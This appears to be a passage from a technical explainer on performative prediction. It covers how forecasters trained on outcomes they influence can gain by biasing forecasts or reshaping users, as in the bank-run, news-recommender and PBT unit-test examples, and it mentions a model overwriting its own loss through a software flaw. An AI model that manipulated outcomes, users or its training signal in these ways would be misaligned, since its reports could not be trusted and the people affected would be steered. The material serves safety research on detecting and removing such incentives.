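The model with the lowest performative risk is the performative optimum. A performatively stable point is a model θ* such that no other model has a lower loss on the data that releasing θ* produces. If the newspaper retrained a stable model on those data, it would get the same model back. For the first bank, the optimum is 0 and the stable point is 0.4. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a single forecast is stable exactly when it is a fixed point.

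The optimal forecast is not always extreme. In an example by Perdomo and colleagues, a program predicts the flip of a coin whose bias depends on a feature x, equal to +1 or −1, and on the forecast itself. The forecast probability of heads is 1/2 + θx, and the true probability is 1/2 + μx + sθx, where s is the strength of the forecast's influence. The stable point is θ = μ/(1 − s), and the optimum is θ = μ/(1 − 2s). If μ is 0.1, s is 0.2 and x is +1, the stable forecast is 0.625, which matches the true probability. The optimal forecast is 0.667, which makes the true probability 0.633. The optimal forecast is slightly exaggerated because exaggeration moves the coin away from an even chance.

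Researchers disagree about whether to aim for a stable point or the optimum. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, argue that focusing on stable points misses the main objective of training, a low loss after release. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, also call the optimum typically more desirable. Oesterheld and colleagues instead want fixed points, because a reader can't base a decision on a forecast that is wrong by an unknown amount. A company that cares only about its own prediction error has reason to prefer the optimum, but a fixed point is better for the newspaper's readers.

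### The two terms in the gradient of performative risk

The performative risk depends on the parameters θ through both the loss and the distribution, so Izzo and colleagues split its gradient into two parts. These correspond to the direct term and the distribution term in reinforcement learning, except that the goal is to minimize a loss rather than maximize a return.

For the first bank, the direct term is 2(p − f(p)) = p − 0.4. The distribution term is f′(p), the effect of the forecast on the probability of a run, times the difference in loss between a run and no run:

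0.5 × [(1 − p)² − p²] = 0.5 − p.

| Forecast p | True probability f(p) | Expected loss | Direct term | Distribution term | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.4 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.22 | −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.29 | +0.5 | −0.4 | +0.1 |

Training moves against the gradient of a loss, so a program that follows the full gradient lowers its forecast to 0. A program that follows only the direct term settles at a forecast of 0.4.

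Izzo and colleagues also write the distribution term in the style of REINFORCE, as the average of ℓ(z; θ) ∇log P_θ(z), where P_θ(z) is the probability of the data z after release. A reinforcement learner can calculate how its parameters change the probability of its own actions, but the newspaper has to estimate how its readers will react. Performative gradient descent, the algorithm of Izzo and colleagues, does this by comparing the data from successive releases. If forecasts of 0.9 and 0.65 lead to runs in 65 and 52.5 percent of cases, the estimated slope is 0.125/0.25 = 0.5. The algorithm adds the estimated distribution term to the ordinary gradient, and under certain conditions it converges to the performative optimum.

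An engineer can include the distribution term without intending to. Treutlein and Hudson, in an essay that became part of the 2023 paper with Oesterheld, compare two ways to train a forecaster on events that its forecasts affect. The first differentiates the loss at the observed outcome. For squared error this gives 2(p − y), which averages over outcomes to 2(p − f(p)), the direct term alone. The second samples forecasts and reinforces those that score well, as in a policy-gradient method. For example, a program might sample forecasts of 0.3 and 0.5 equally often. If the chance of a run were 0.4 whatever the newspaper printed, both forecasts would have an expected loss of 0.25. With the readers' reaction, the losses are 0.23 and 0.25, so the program learns to favour the lower forecast. It needs no model of the readers, because the scores already include the effect of their reaction. Learning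 a table of expected scores for each forecast and choosing the forecast with the best score has the same effect.

The language-model forecasters discussed earlier had no such incentive, because the events had already happened or the forecasters could not affect them. If developers published a model's forecasts and then used them for this kind of training, the same reward formula would favour forecasts that make events more predictable.

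Perdomo and colleagues point out that any performative prediction problem can be rewritten as a reinforcement-learning problem. In Kehrenberg and colleagues' version, the released model is the action, the distribution map gives the resulting state, and the risk takes the place of the reward. In the basic theory, people react to each model as if it were the first, so the problem is closer to a bandit problem than to one with long episodes. But the developer sees more than a bandit learner would, because the release produces a whole dataset, not just a score.

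### Why strictly proper scoring rules do not secure honest forecasts

Squared error is only one scoring rule, so one might hope that another would make honesty optimal. Let S(p, q) be the expected score of a forecast p when the true probability is q, with high scores being good. Every strictly proper rule for two outcomes has the form

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p).

Here G(p) is the expected score of an honest forecast of p, and g is the slope of G. G is strictly convex, meaning its graph curves upwards. For negative squared error, G(p) = −p(1 − p) and g(p) = 2p − 1. G is lowest at p = 0.5, because an even chance is the hardest to predict.

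Now replace q by f(p) and differentiate:

d/dp S(p, f(p)) = g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)f′(p).

The first part is the direct term, which is zero at an honest forecast. The second part, the distribution term, is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point (f′(p) = 0) or lies exactly at the bottom of the curve G. For the first bank, the distribution term at the honest forecast is −0.2 × 0.5 = −0.1, so the program can improve its score by forecasting slightly below the honest value.

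Oesterheld and colleagues prove two general results. First, for any strictly proper scoring rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reaction f that has its only fixed point at that probability and for which some other forecast scores better. This is true even if changing the forecast always changes the true probability by a smaller amount. Second, if the rule is smooth and f is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth reactions, then with probability 1 no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both honest and optimal.

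Cross-entropy has the same problem. For the first bank, expected cross-entropy is lowest at a forecast of about 0.18, which makes the true chance of a run about 0.29. This program's forecast doesn't go all the way to 0, because the penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit, but it is still 11 percentage points too low.

The derivative also shows how large the error can be. At an optimum strictly between 0 and 1, the two parts cancel, so

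p − f(p) = f′(p) g(p)/g′(p).

The error grows with the forecaster's influence and depends on the shape of the scoring rule. If a change in the forecast moves the true probability by at most L times as much, the error with squared-error scoring is at most L/2. For the first bank, this limit is 0.25 and the actual error is 0.20. If L is below 1, the optimal forecast also lies within L/(2(1 − L)) of the fixed point. For this bank, that limit is 0.5 and the actual distance is 0.4. Perdomo and colleagues had proved a similar limit for general models, which is also 0.5 here.

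To find typical errors, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear rules for how the probabilities of five outcomes respond to a forecast. They then calculated the optimal forecast under the quadratic score for each rule, and 948 of these calculations finished in time. The distance between the forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10 and was above 0.138 in a quarter of cases. The forecaster often has a lot of influence in these toy models, so the figures are weak evidence of how wrong a real forecaster would be.

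For two outcomes, a scoring rule can be designed to make the error as small as desired by keeping g(p)/g′(p) small everywhere. An exponential slope g(p) = e^{Kp} does this because the ratio is then 1/K. With K = 50, the best forecast for the first bank is 0.42 and the true chance is 0.41. But this rule penalizes the same small misreport about 4,200 times as heavily when the true probability is 2/3 as when it is 1/2, so a model trained with it might barely learn to distinguish lower probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that can guarantee such small errors has penalties that vary exponentially.

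With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule eliminates the error in the worst case. When the forecaster's influence is weak, this error is at least proportional to the strength of that influence. Changing the scoring rule can therefore reduce the incentive in simple cases, but a general remedy has to change how the forecaster's influence enters the optimization.

### Retraining and stop-gradients

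One such remedy is ordinary retraining. The newspaper releases a forecast, records what happens, fits a new forecast to those data and releases that. Each fit treats the recorded data as given. If the first forecast is 0.9, runs happen in 65 percent of cases, so the next forecast is 0.65. The next three are 0.525, 0.4625 and 0.43125, and each round halves the distance to 0.4.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges when three quantities are in the right proportion:

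- The sensitivity s limits how far the data distribution moves when the model's parameters move by one unit. They measure this with the earth mover's distance, the average distance over which one must shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
- The smoothness β limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes as the parameters or the data change.
- The strong convexity γ is the least upward curvature of the loss.

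If ρ = sβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining shrinks the distance between any two models to at most ρ times its previous value. Exactly one stable point then exists, and retraining converges to it from any starting model. For the first bank, s is 0.5 and both β and γ are 2, so ρ is 0.5, which is the halving just described.

Retraining can fail to settle if any one of these conditions does not hold. For example, if readers reacted so strongly against the forecast that f(p) = 1 − p, then ρ would be 1 and the forecasts would alternate between 0.9 and 0.1 forever, even though 0.5 is a fixed point.

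Putting a stop-gradient on f(p) gives a more gradual version of retraining. For the first bank, the program then follows the direct term p − 0.4. With a step size of 0.1, a forecast of 0.9 becomes 0.85, then 0.805, then 0.7645, and approaches 0.4. Treutlein and Hudson prove that under a strictly proper rule, the forecasts where this training can stop, apart from 0 and 1, are fixed points, provided the slope g is increasing there. They also show that small steps converge to a nearby fixed point whenever the slope of f is below 1 there. Full retraining needs a slope between −1 and 1 to converge. Small steps therefore reach 0.5 even when f(p) = 1 − p, where full retraining kept overshooting.

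They describe the two objectives as two games. In one, a forecaster chooses the forecast and a second player sets the probability to match the world's reaction, and neither anticipates the other. An equilibrium of this game is a fixed point. In the other game, the forecaster moves first and takes the second player's reaction into account, which leads to the performative optimum.

An engineer can also reduce each forecaster's influence. In a prediction market, the published probability is an average over many traders. Treutlein and Hudson show that the error in each trader's best report is proportional to that trader's share of the market. If ten equally weighted forecasters determined the published forecast for the first bank, each would report about 0.389 when the true chance was 0.394. The market as a whole would still affect the bank as much as a single newspaper would.

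When a forecast strongly influences its outcome, regularization can stabilize retraining, but the resulting predictions may not match the outcomes. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies outcomes that combine a signal independent of the model with a multiple of the model's prediction. In its example, a video platform predicts how long people will watch a video and promotes videos with high predictions. Suppose a video's quality accounts for 2 minutes of watch time and promotion adds 1.5 times the prediction. Starting from 0, retrained predictions would be 2, 5, 9.5 and so on without limit. Adding the square of the prediction to the loss as a penalty makes each new prediction half of what it would otherwise be. Retraining then converges to a prediction of 4 minutes, although people watch for 8.

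At that prediction, however, people watch for 2 + 1.5 × 4 = 8 minutes, twice as long as predicted. If promotion affects all videos equally, the predictions still rank them by quality, which is the signal Hardt wants to recover. Adding the same penalty to a proper scoring rule would make it improper. Hardt also shows that when the influence is linear, its strength can be calculated from three successive predictions. For the first bank, the forecasts 0.9, 0.65 and 0.525 give the slope of 0.5, the independent part of 0.2 and the fixed point of 0.4, without further retraining.

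### Several honest forecasts for the same event

The first bank has only one fixed point because its depositors react moderately. In the example that Oesterheld and colleagues give, the reaction is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent are then all correct once published. A reader checking the newspaper's record would find no error in any of them, but which one the newspaper publishes determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

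The first forecast determines which fixed point retraining approaches. The slope of f is 0.4 at the lowest fixed point, 1.225 at the middle one and 0.64 at the highest, so the outer two attract nearby forecasts and the middle one repels them. Forecasts that start at 0.55 fall towards 0.1, while those that start at 0.65 rise towards 0.9. Training with a stop-gradient and small steps leads to the same two fixed points. Raising the first forecast from 0.55 to 0.65 therefore changes the eventual chance of a run from 10 to 90 percent, although the training never compares the two outcomes.

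Following the full gradient is worse in a different way, because a program can reduce its error by making a bank run more likely. The honest forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected squared error of 0.09. The performative optimum is a forecast of 1, which has an expected squared error of only 0.054 but makes a run 94.6 percent likely, when an honest forecast of 0.1 would have kept that probability at 10 percent.

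Treutlein and Hudson give two reasons to prefer the stop-gradient. A forecaster trained with it reports its true beliefs, and it does not choose a fixed point based on its score. This may be enough if the people in charge can ensure that there is only one fixed point and that its consequences are acceptable. Otherwise the result depends on the starting forecast and the search procedure. A program that tried forecasts upwards from 0 would stop at 0.1, while one that tried them downwards from 1 would stop at 0.9. Treutlein and Hudson also warn that a forecaster could act on the world to help it find a fixed point, and conclude that the safest predictors would forecast only things they cannot influence. The choice between fixed points is also a problem for LawZero's proposed predictor.

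Even if every learning algorithm uses a stop-gradient in its update, engineers who compare several algorithms and keep the one with the lowest total loss after release will favour those that exploit their influence on the outcome. Whether trained systems find such strategies is an empirical question.

### Stability without limits on how people react

The convergence theorem requires outcomes to react weakly and gradually to the forecast, and many real reactions are neither weak nor gradual. Schools in Wisconsin, for example, give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and the actual chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff. Suppose that regulators always prevent a bank run when the forecast probability of a run is 0.5 or higher, and that a run always happens when the forecast is lower. No forecast is then correct, and retraining on the latest outcome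 makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1.

Even when a stable model exists, finding it can be very hard. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that the problem is PPAD-complete once ρ is slightly above 1. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but researchers do not expect an efficient method for the hardest of them, which include finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game. The result holds even for squared error and a linear reaction, the same combination as in the first bank. The difficulty comes from having many parameters that affect each other. For a single probability and a continuous reaction, one can find a fixed point by repeatedly halving an interval.

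*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids both problems by letting the forecaster choose at random from several models. A mixture of models is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produced. The paper shows that no-regret algorithms, a large family of ordinary learning methods, lead to stable mixtures whatever the distribution map. An algorithm's regret is its total loss over T rounds minus the total loss that the best fixed model would have had on the same data. A no-regret algorithm's regret grows more slowly than T.

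In each round, the data come from the distribution that the current model produces. The regret guarantee applies because it holds for any sequence of data, including data that depend on the model. Random differences between the drawn data and their expected values average out. A uniform mixture of all the models released so far is therefore stable up to an error equal to the regret divided by T, the number of rounds. For gradient descent on convex losses, this error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The argument also covers several forecasters who affect the same data, and reactions that depend on the whole history of released models.

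In the example of the bank with the regulators, suppose the newspaper retrains on all past outcomes instead of only the latest one, so that each forecast is the share of earlier rounds with a run. After a first forecast of 0.9, the forecasts are 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and so on, approaching 0.5. Runs happen in every second round, so no constant forecast would have done better in the long term. But a person who knew the regulators' rule could predict with certainty in every round whether a run would follow.

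Requiring a stable mixture is therefore a weaker standard than requiring an honest forecast. In the example of the bank with three fixed points, if the newspaper prints 0 half the time and 1 half the time, the true chances of a run are 8 and 95 percent respectively, so both forecasts are wrong. The mixture still meets the definition of stability because its average squared error is 0.07, while the best constant forecast on the same data would have an error of 0.25.

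Treutlein and Hudson come closer to requiring honest forecasts by comparing the forecaster with a stronger rival, which may report the true chance f(p) in every round. If f is continuous, the forecaster has low regret against this rival only if its forecasts are close to the true chances on average. The example of the bank with the regulators shows that if f is not continuous, it may be impossible for any forecaster to meet this standard. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) instead uses multicalibration, which requires predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies across many groups of cases. A newspaper would fail that test if runs followed 8 percent of its forecasts of 0.

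The no-regret approach can require too many releases to be practical, since a company may be able to replace its model only a few dozen times a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reduces the number of releases from a power of 1/ε to roughly d log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error and d is the number of parameters. This is still far too many for a large neural network. If ρ is at most 1, the average of the models in the mixture is itself stable, so the newspaper can stop randomizing. Both papers rely on convex losses for their practical methods, and the second gives a nonconvex loss for which every mixture is far from stable. The loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its parameters, so these guarantees don't carry over directly to language models.

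These results show that an algorithm can find some stable solution, but they don't determine which one. For the bank with three fixed points, the newspaper could stably print 0.1 every time, print 0.9 every time, or switch between them at random. Which of these it ends up doing depends on the algorithm, its starting point and chance. Under Hardt's conditions, the starting point doesn't matter, because a linear reaction that is weak enough has a single fixed point and retraining converges to it from any starting point. But he assumes that the reaction is linear, which would not hold for depositors who panic above some threshold.

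Stable solutions may also have a high loss. If readers made every forecast come true, so that f(p) = p, a forecast of 0.5 would be stable but have the highest expected squared error of any forecast, 0.25. Farina and Perdomo cite other cases in which a stable solution maximizes the performative risk. They ask which conditions on the distribution map would make stable points optimal, so that methods for finding stable points would also minimize the loss. For a strictly proper score, a forecast that is both stable and optimal is the honest forecast with the most predictable outcome. If stable points were optimal, a newspaper that used a stop-gradient would therefore still steer its bank towards whichever outcome was easiest to predict, even though its training never rewarded that choice.

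## When does a learner exploit an influence that its gradient ignores?

With a stop-gradient, the newspaper's program settles on the honest forecast of 0.4, because the update leaves out the benefit of influencing readers. But other parts of a training process also depend on a model's scores, and some of them can still reward influencing readers.

### A causal test for incentives

Whether influence would raise the system's score depends on the task, so one can check this before choosing a learning algorithm. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) do so with a causal influence diagram, which has a node for the system's decision, a node for its score and a node for each relevant part of the world. An arrow runs from one node to another if the first directly affects the second. The system can have an incentive to control some part of the world only if the arrows lead from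 the decision, through that part, to the score.

| Task | Paths from the output to the score | Can there be an incentive to influence the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting breakdowns from an old log | forecast → loss | No, because no arrow leads from the forecast to the breakdown |
| Forecasting a bank run that readers can cause | forecast → loss; forecast → readers → run → loss | Yes |
| Maintaining the machine | maintenance → cost → return; maintenance → condition of the machine → return | Yes |

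*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) draws the same contrast between prediction with and without feedback. In its example, a trusted system predicts that a company's stock will be worthless in a week, the prediction drives the company into bankruptcy, and the system gets full reward for accuracy.

Formally, let U be the system's score, X some part of the world, and U_{X_d} the score the system would get if it kept its decision but X took the value it would have had under another decision d. The system has an incentive to control X if, under every optimal policy, E[U_{X_d}] differs from E[U] for some d. For the first bank, the optimal forecast is 0, with an expected loss of 0.20. If the program were still scored on that forecast but readers reacted as though the newspaper had printed 1, a run would be 70 percent likely and the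 expected loss would be 0.70. The same substitution would not change the expected loss for a forecast of tomorrow's temperature.

The diagram has to include the process that produced the training labels. If the diagram for the frozen batch of nudge episodes began at the start of training, it would leave out the path from each recorded action through the world to its return label.

Engineers can also use the diagram to redesign a task. A recommender rewarded for each click can have an incentive to change the user's opinions, because its posts affect those opinions and the opinions affect later clicks. Everitt, Carey and colleagues suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. This removes the path from posts to reward through changed opinions, provided that the separate model has not learned how earlier posts change people.

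The test can rule out an incentive, but a path shows only that one is possible, and the diagram doesn't show how strong it is. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), an earlier version of this work, adds that a missing incentive means little if another variable acts as a proxy. A recommender with no incentive to change opinions may still change them while optimizing something correlated with them.

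The result can also depend on what one counts as the agent. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, considers a program that estimates the expected reward Q(s, d) of each action d in state s and takes the action with the highest estimate. If the diagram represents the program as maximizing its actual reward, it contains a path through the state that the action produces. If the diagram represents only the part that picks the action with the highest Q, that path is absent, because the program computes Q from s and d. Both diagrams describe the same physical program, and its influence on the next state may be finely tuned to the reward even when that influence is classified as a side effect in the diagram.

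### Present, revealed and pursued

The causal test assumes an optimal policy, and a trained model may be far from optimal. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, therefore distinguish three properties of an incentive:

- An incentive for some behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance.
- It is *revealed* to a learner if that learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to show the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*.
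- The learner *pursues* it if it actually shows the behaviour.

For example, memorizing the answers to a test set would improve a classifier's test score, so there is an incentive to memorize them. Engineers hide this incentive by keeping the test set out of training. Similarly, the stop-gradient hides the newspaper program's incentive to influence its readers.

Even when training reveals an incentive, a learner may fail to pursue it because the learner is too small, has trained too briefly or has been unlucky. Krueger and colleagues therefore built very simple environments, called unit tests, where a learner should easily find any strategy that its training reveals. A learner passes if it ignores the opportunity to influence its future data.

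### A biased prediction that makes the next one easier

The supervised unit test has no inputs. At each step, the learner predicts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, which both average 0. The variance of y₂ is always 1. The variance of y₁ is σ², unless the learner's previous prediction of y₂ was above 0.5, in which case y₁ is exactly 0.

The intended predictions for y₁ and y₂ are both 0. If σ² is 1, their expected squared errors add up to 2 at each step. A learner that always predicts slightly more than 0.5 for y₂ raises its expected error on y₂ from 1 to about 1.25 but removes the whole error on y₁, so its total loss falls from 2 to about 1.25.

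Ordinary gradient descent passes this test. The average gradient with respect to the prediction of y₂ is twice that prediction, so training pulls it towards 0. The benefit of exploiting the influence appears one step later, as a smaller error on y₁, and the gradient of that error adjusts only the prediction of y₁.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training (PBT), which tunes settings such as the learning rate. PBT trains many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it ranks them by performance and replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, including their parameters. It then randomly changes the settings. Gradient descent still updates each learner between rounds of copying.

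In this experiment, PBT scored each learner by its loss on the last step of the interval. When random variation pushed a learner's prediction of y₂ above 0.5, its next y₁ became easy to predict, its loss tended to fall, and PBT was more likely to copy that learner. With large populations, learners often failed the test, even though the loss function and gradient update were unchanged.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

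The other unit test is a reinforcement-learning task in which the reward depends on the learner's current action and its previous one:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward and takes 1 from the next. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5. The learner uses REINFORCE with a discount factor of 0, so each update counts only the current reward, and the intended behaviour is to defect.

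Without PBT, learners almost always came to defect, but with PBT many cooperated. Krueger and colleagues ran populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners and found more cooperation in larger populations and when PBT ran at shorter intervals. Large populations are more likely to contain a learner that happens to cooperate a lot, and short intervals give PBT more chances to copy it.

PBT led to cooperation even at T = 1, when it judged each learner by a single reward, so the effect doesn't require a longer interval that includes some of the later benefits of cooperation. It occurs because the reward depends on the previous action, which usually came from a similar policy. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step ago, so it is likely to be in the better row of the table.

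Krueger and colleagues give the beginning of an example with five learners and no gradient updates. All five cooperate until learner 1 switches to defecting. If PBT replaces the worst learner with a copy of the best after every step, the example continues like this:

| Step | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3 to 5 | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Learner 1 replaces learner 2 |
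| 2 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Learner 2 replaces learner 1, with no effect |
| 3 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator replaces learner 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator replaces learner 1, with no effect |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator replaces learner 2 |

Each learner that starts defecting benefits from it once. After that, the defectors have the lowest scores, and by the end of step 5 all five learners cooperate again.

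To separate the two explanations, the researchers replaced PBT with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximize the sum of the last T rewards, which led to cooperation only when T was above 1. A longer horizon is therefore enough to reveal the incentive, but PBT can reveal it even without one.

The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves every learner to a different copy of the environment at each step, so a learner's cooperation benefits whichever learner arrives next. If half of a large population cooperates, then without swapping, cooperators earn 0 per step and defectors −0.5. With swapping, every learner has an even chance of arriving after a cooperator, so cooperators average −0.5 and defectors 0, which leads PBT to favour defectors.

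Context swapping brought the results of both unit tests close to those without PBT. The main exception was a population of 10 with T = 1, where learners still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

### Cooperation through correlation alone

Krueger and colleagues also found cooperation in a learner with no outer loop. It used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0, which keeps an average of the rewards that followed each action. The learner took the action with the higher average, except in 10 percent of steps, when it chose at random. In 3 of the 5 runs they show first, it kept cooperating about 80 to 90 percent of the time.

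The learner alternates between cooperating and defecting because its actions come in long runs. If the previous action were instead equally likely to be either, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5, and the learner would defect. While the learner mostly cooperates, however, cooperation earns about −0.05 on average and an occasional defection about 0.45. These defections raise the average for defecting until the learner switches. After the switch, only the first defection earns 0.5 and most of the following ones earn −0.5. The average for defecting soon drops below that for cooperating, and the learner switches back.

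In the runs that failed the test, both averages stayed near −0.07. For cooperation, this means that 7 percent of cooperative actions followed a defection, and for defection, that 43 percent of defections followed cooperation. Over a long run, the learner must switch equally often in each direction, so it cooperates 0.43/(0.43 + 0.07) = 86 percent of the time, which matches the observed behaviour.

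This learner never estimates how an action affects later rewards. It averages rewards without conditioning on the previous action, so it credits cooperation for rewards that are high because it had already been cooperating. Policy-dependent data did not cause this error in DAgger, because the expert's label for a state was the same however the learner had reached it.

The result is fragile, however. It appeared only when the researchers started the learner in the cooperative state and gave it an artificial memory of defecting twice for a reward of −0.5. Otherwise, the learner always learned to defect, which passes the test. Even with this start, only 10 of 30 runs failed. The failures did persist when the researchers extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000, and context swapping prevented them in every run.

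### A news recommender

Krueger and colleagues' last experiment simulates a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives and a small neural network predicts which article the user will click. The site puts the predicted article at the top of the page. Showing it there makes that type of user more likely to return, in proportion to their interest in the article, and always increases their interest in its topic. The network trains on the observed clicks by ordinary supervised learning.

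The network can raise its accuracy by predicting better or by making users more predictable. The site might lose the types of user that are hard to predict, or its users' interests might narrow. The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders, each with its own copy of the user population, and compared runs with and without population-based training (PBT), which copied the most accurate recommenders every 10 steps.

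PBT made the recommenders more accurate and sped up their learning. It also made the user base and the users' interests change faster, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often, so some of the extra change could be a by-product of better predictions. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders of equal accuracy. PBT was associated with more change in users than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60 percent, but with less change when accuracy was below 60 percent.

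The extra change among accurate recommenders suggests that PBT had revealed the incentive, but the evidence is weaker than in the unit tests, where better predictions could not produce the suspicious behaviour. The simulation also assumes that every recommendation increases interest in its topic. The pattern held across settings as long as the user types were about equally common at first and the user base changed faster than individual interests.

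Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the change in users when combined with PBT. In the unit tests, an action's effect lasts one step, so it is gone by the time the learner returns to the same copy, but changes in users' interests last much longer. The copies' user populations also become more different over time, so a recommender that suits one may not suit the next.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, tested the same simulation with 100 random seeds. Context swapping slowed the change in users' interests at first but eventually increased it. Swapping slowed learning early on, then acted as a regularizer that made the recommenders more accurate, and more accurate recommenders change interests faster.

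Their own method changes the score that PBT uses for selection. It calculates how well each recommender would have done if its recommendations had not affected users' interests. One version keeps the interests at their starting values, and another simulates how they would have developed under random recommendations. Both versions remove the path in the causal diagram from recommendations through interests to the score. The researchers kept the path through users' loyalty because they considered it acceptable for a site to win loyal users with good recommendations.

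This reduced the change in interests but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some change. Accuracy was similar, and training took less than 15 percent longer. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the affected part of the world is *stable*, meaning that behaviour not aimed at changing it is unlikely to do harm. The method also needs a good model of what would have happened without the system's influence, which is easy to get in a simulation but often impossible from experiments on real users.

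### Why the benefit goes to the wrong part of the network

Gradient descent alone passed both unit tests, and Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019) offers a general explanation. Suppose a network can make a later question much easier by answering an earlier one slightly worse. The update on the earlier question discourages the worse answer. The update on the later question strengthens whatever produced the right answer there, which may not be what made the question easy. Demski compares the parts of the network that benefit to parasites, because they gain from the manipulation without bearing the loss on the earlier question.

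Write a₁(θ) for the answer to the earlier question and L₂(θ, a₁) for the loss on the later one. The full derivative of the later loss is

∂L₂/∂θ + (∂L₂/∂a₁)(da₁/dθ).

A supervised update uses only ∂L₂/∂θ. It omits the effect of one answer on another example, which is a small version of the distribution term. Reinforcement learning includes this effect by giving an action credit for later rewards. Demski considers the omission desirable in a predictor, which should change its beliefs to fit the world rather than change the world to fit its beliefs.

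The separation can fail by chance. Suppose answering "yes" to the earlier question makes "yes" the right answer to the later one. If the same parameters produce both answers, the update on the later question also makes "yes" more likely on the earlier one. Demski calls such cases fragile, because other parts of the network may learn to give the later answer without causing the manipulation.

The argument covers only an answer's effect on other examples, not its effect on the outcome it predicts, as when a forecast of a bank run changes whether the run happens.

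In a reply to the essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that reinforcement learning has the same kind of boundary in a different place. Learning algorithms treat their data points as independent samples. A data point in supervised learning is one question with its answer, so the updates ignore effects on the next question, while in reinforcement learning a data point is a whole episode, so the updates ignore effects on the next episode. A maintenance policy trained on three-week episodes would get no credit for leaving the machine in good condition for week four. Demski had similarly described discounting as a soft episode boundary, because it makes distant rewards count for almost nothing.

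Demski did not accept that independent sampling explains the whole effect. Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of prediction that weighs every computable hypothesis by how well it has predicted the data so far, does not assume independent samples. It still does not systematically favour manipulation, because a hypothesis gets credit for accuracy whether or not it influenced the published prediction.

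Suppose a manipulative hypothesis has nine times the weight of an honest one. On each hard question, the manipulative hypothesis gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 to make the next question easy, while the honest one gives it 0.8. Both do equally well on the easy questions. Each hard question multiplies the honest hypothesis's relative weight by 1.6, so after five hard questions it has overtaken the manipulative one, which loses control over the predictions.

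Wei Dai, another commenter, objected that this protects only against manipulating other examples. Training might produce a model that pursues a goal, such as a low number in the memory location where the computer stores the loss. Such a model would answer ordinary questions well, but a sufficiently capable one might find an output that exploits a software flaw to overwrite the loss or the label for the current question. Another participant thought training would produce simpler goals. Dai answered that simpler goals might not score as well if the data were diverse enough and training went on long enough. Demski's argument doesn't settle this, because it covers which behaviour the updates reinforce, not which goals a model might form.

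### When does selection bring the incentive back?

In the same discussion, one commenter argued that evolutionary algorithms, which copy and mutate whole models according to their performance, would favour parameters that reduce future losses, even if they increase current ones. Demski doubted that this would last, and the commenter later withdrew the argument. If all the models face the same stream of questions, a model that makes the next question easier also makes it easier for its competitors.

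This seems to conflict with Krueger and colleagues' results, since PBT is also a form of evolutionary selection. The difference is that their learners had separate environments. The supervised unit test shows how much this matters. Suppose σ² is 1 and one learner in a large population always predicts slightly more than 0.5 for y₂, while the rest predict 0. In a shared environment, assume that one such prediction is enough to make the next y₁ easy for everyone. The expected losses per step are:

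| Arrangement | Biased learner | Typical honest learner | Selection favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each learner keeps its own environment | 1.25 | 2 | The biased learner |
| All learners share one environment | 1.25 | 1 | Honest learners |
| Context swapping | 2.25 | 2 | Honest learners |

The biased prediction carries a penalty of 0.25 in every row. Selection favors it only when the same learner also gets the benefit, even if no gradient connects the prediction to that benefit. Krueger and colleagues used separate environments without swapping in the experiments where PBT revealed the incentive.

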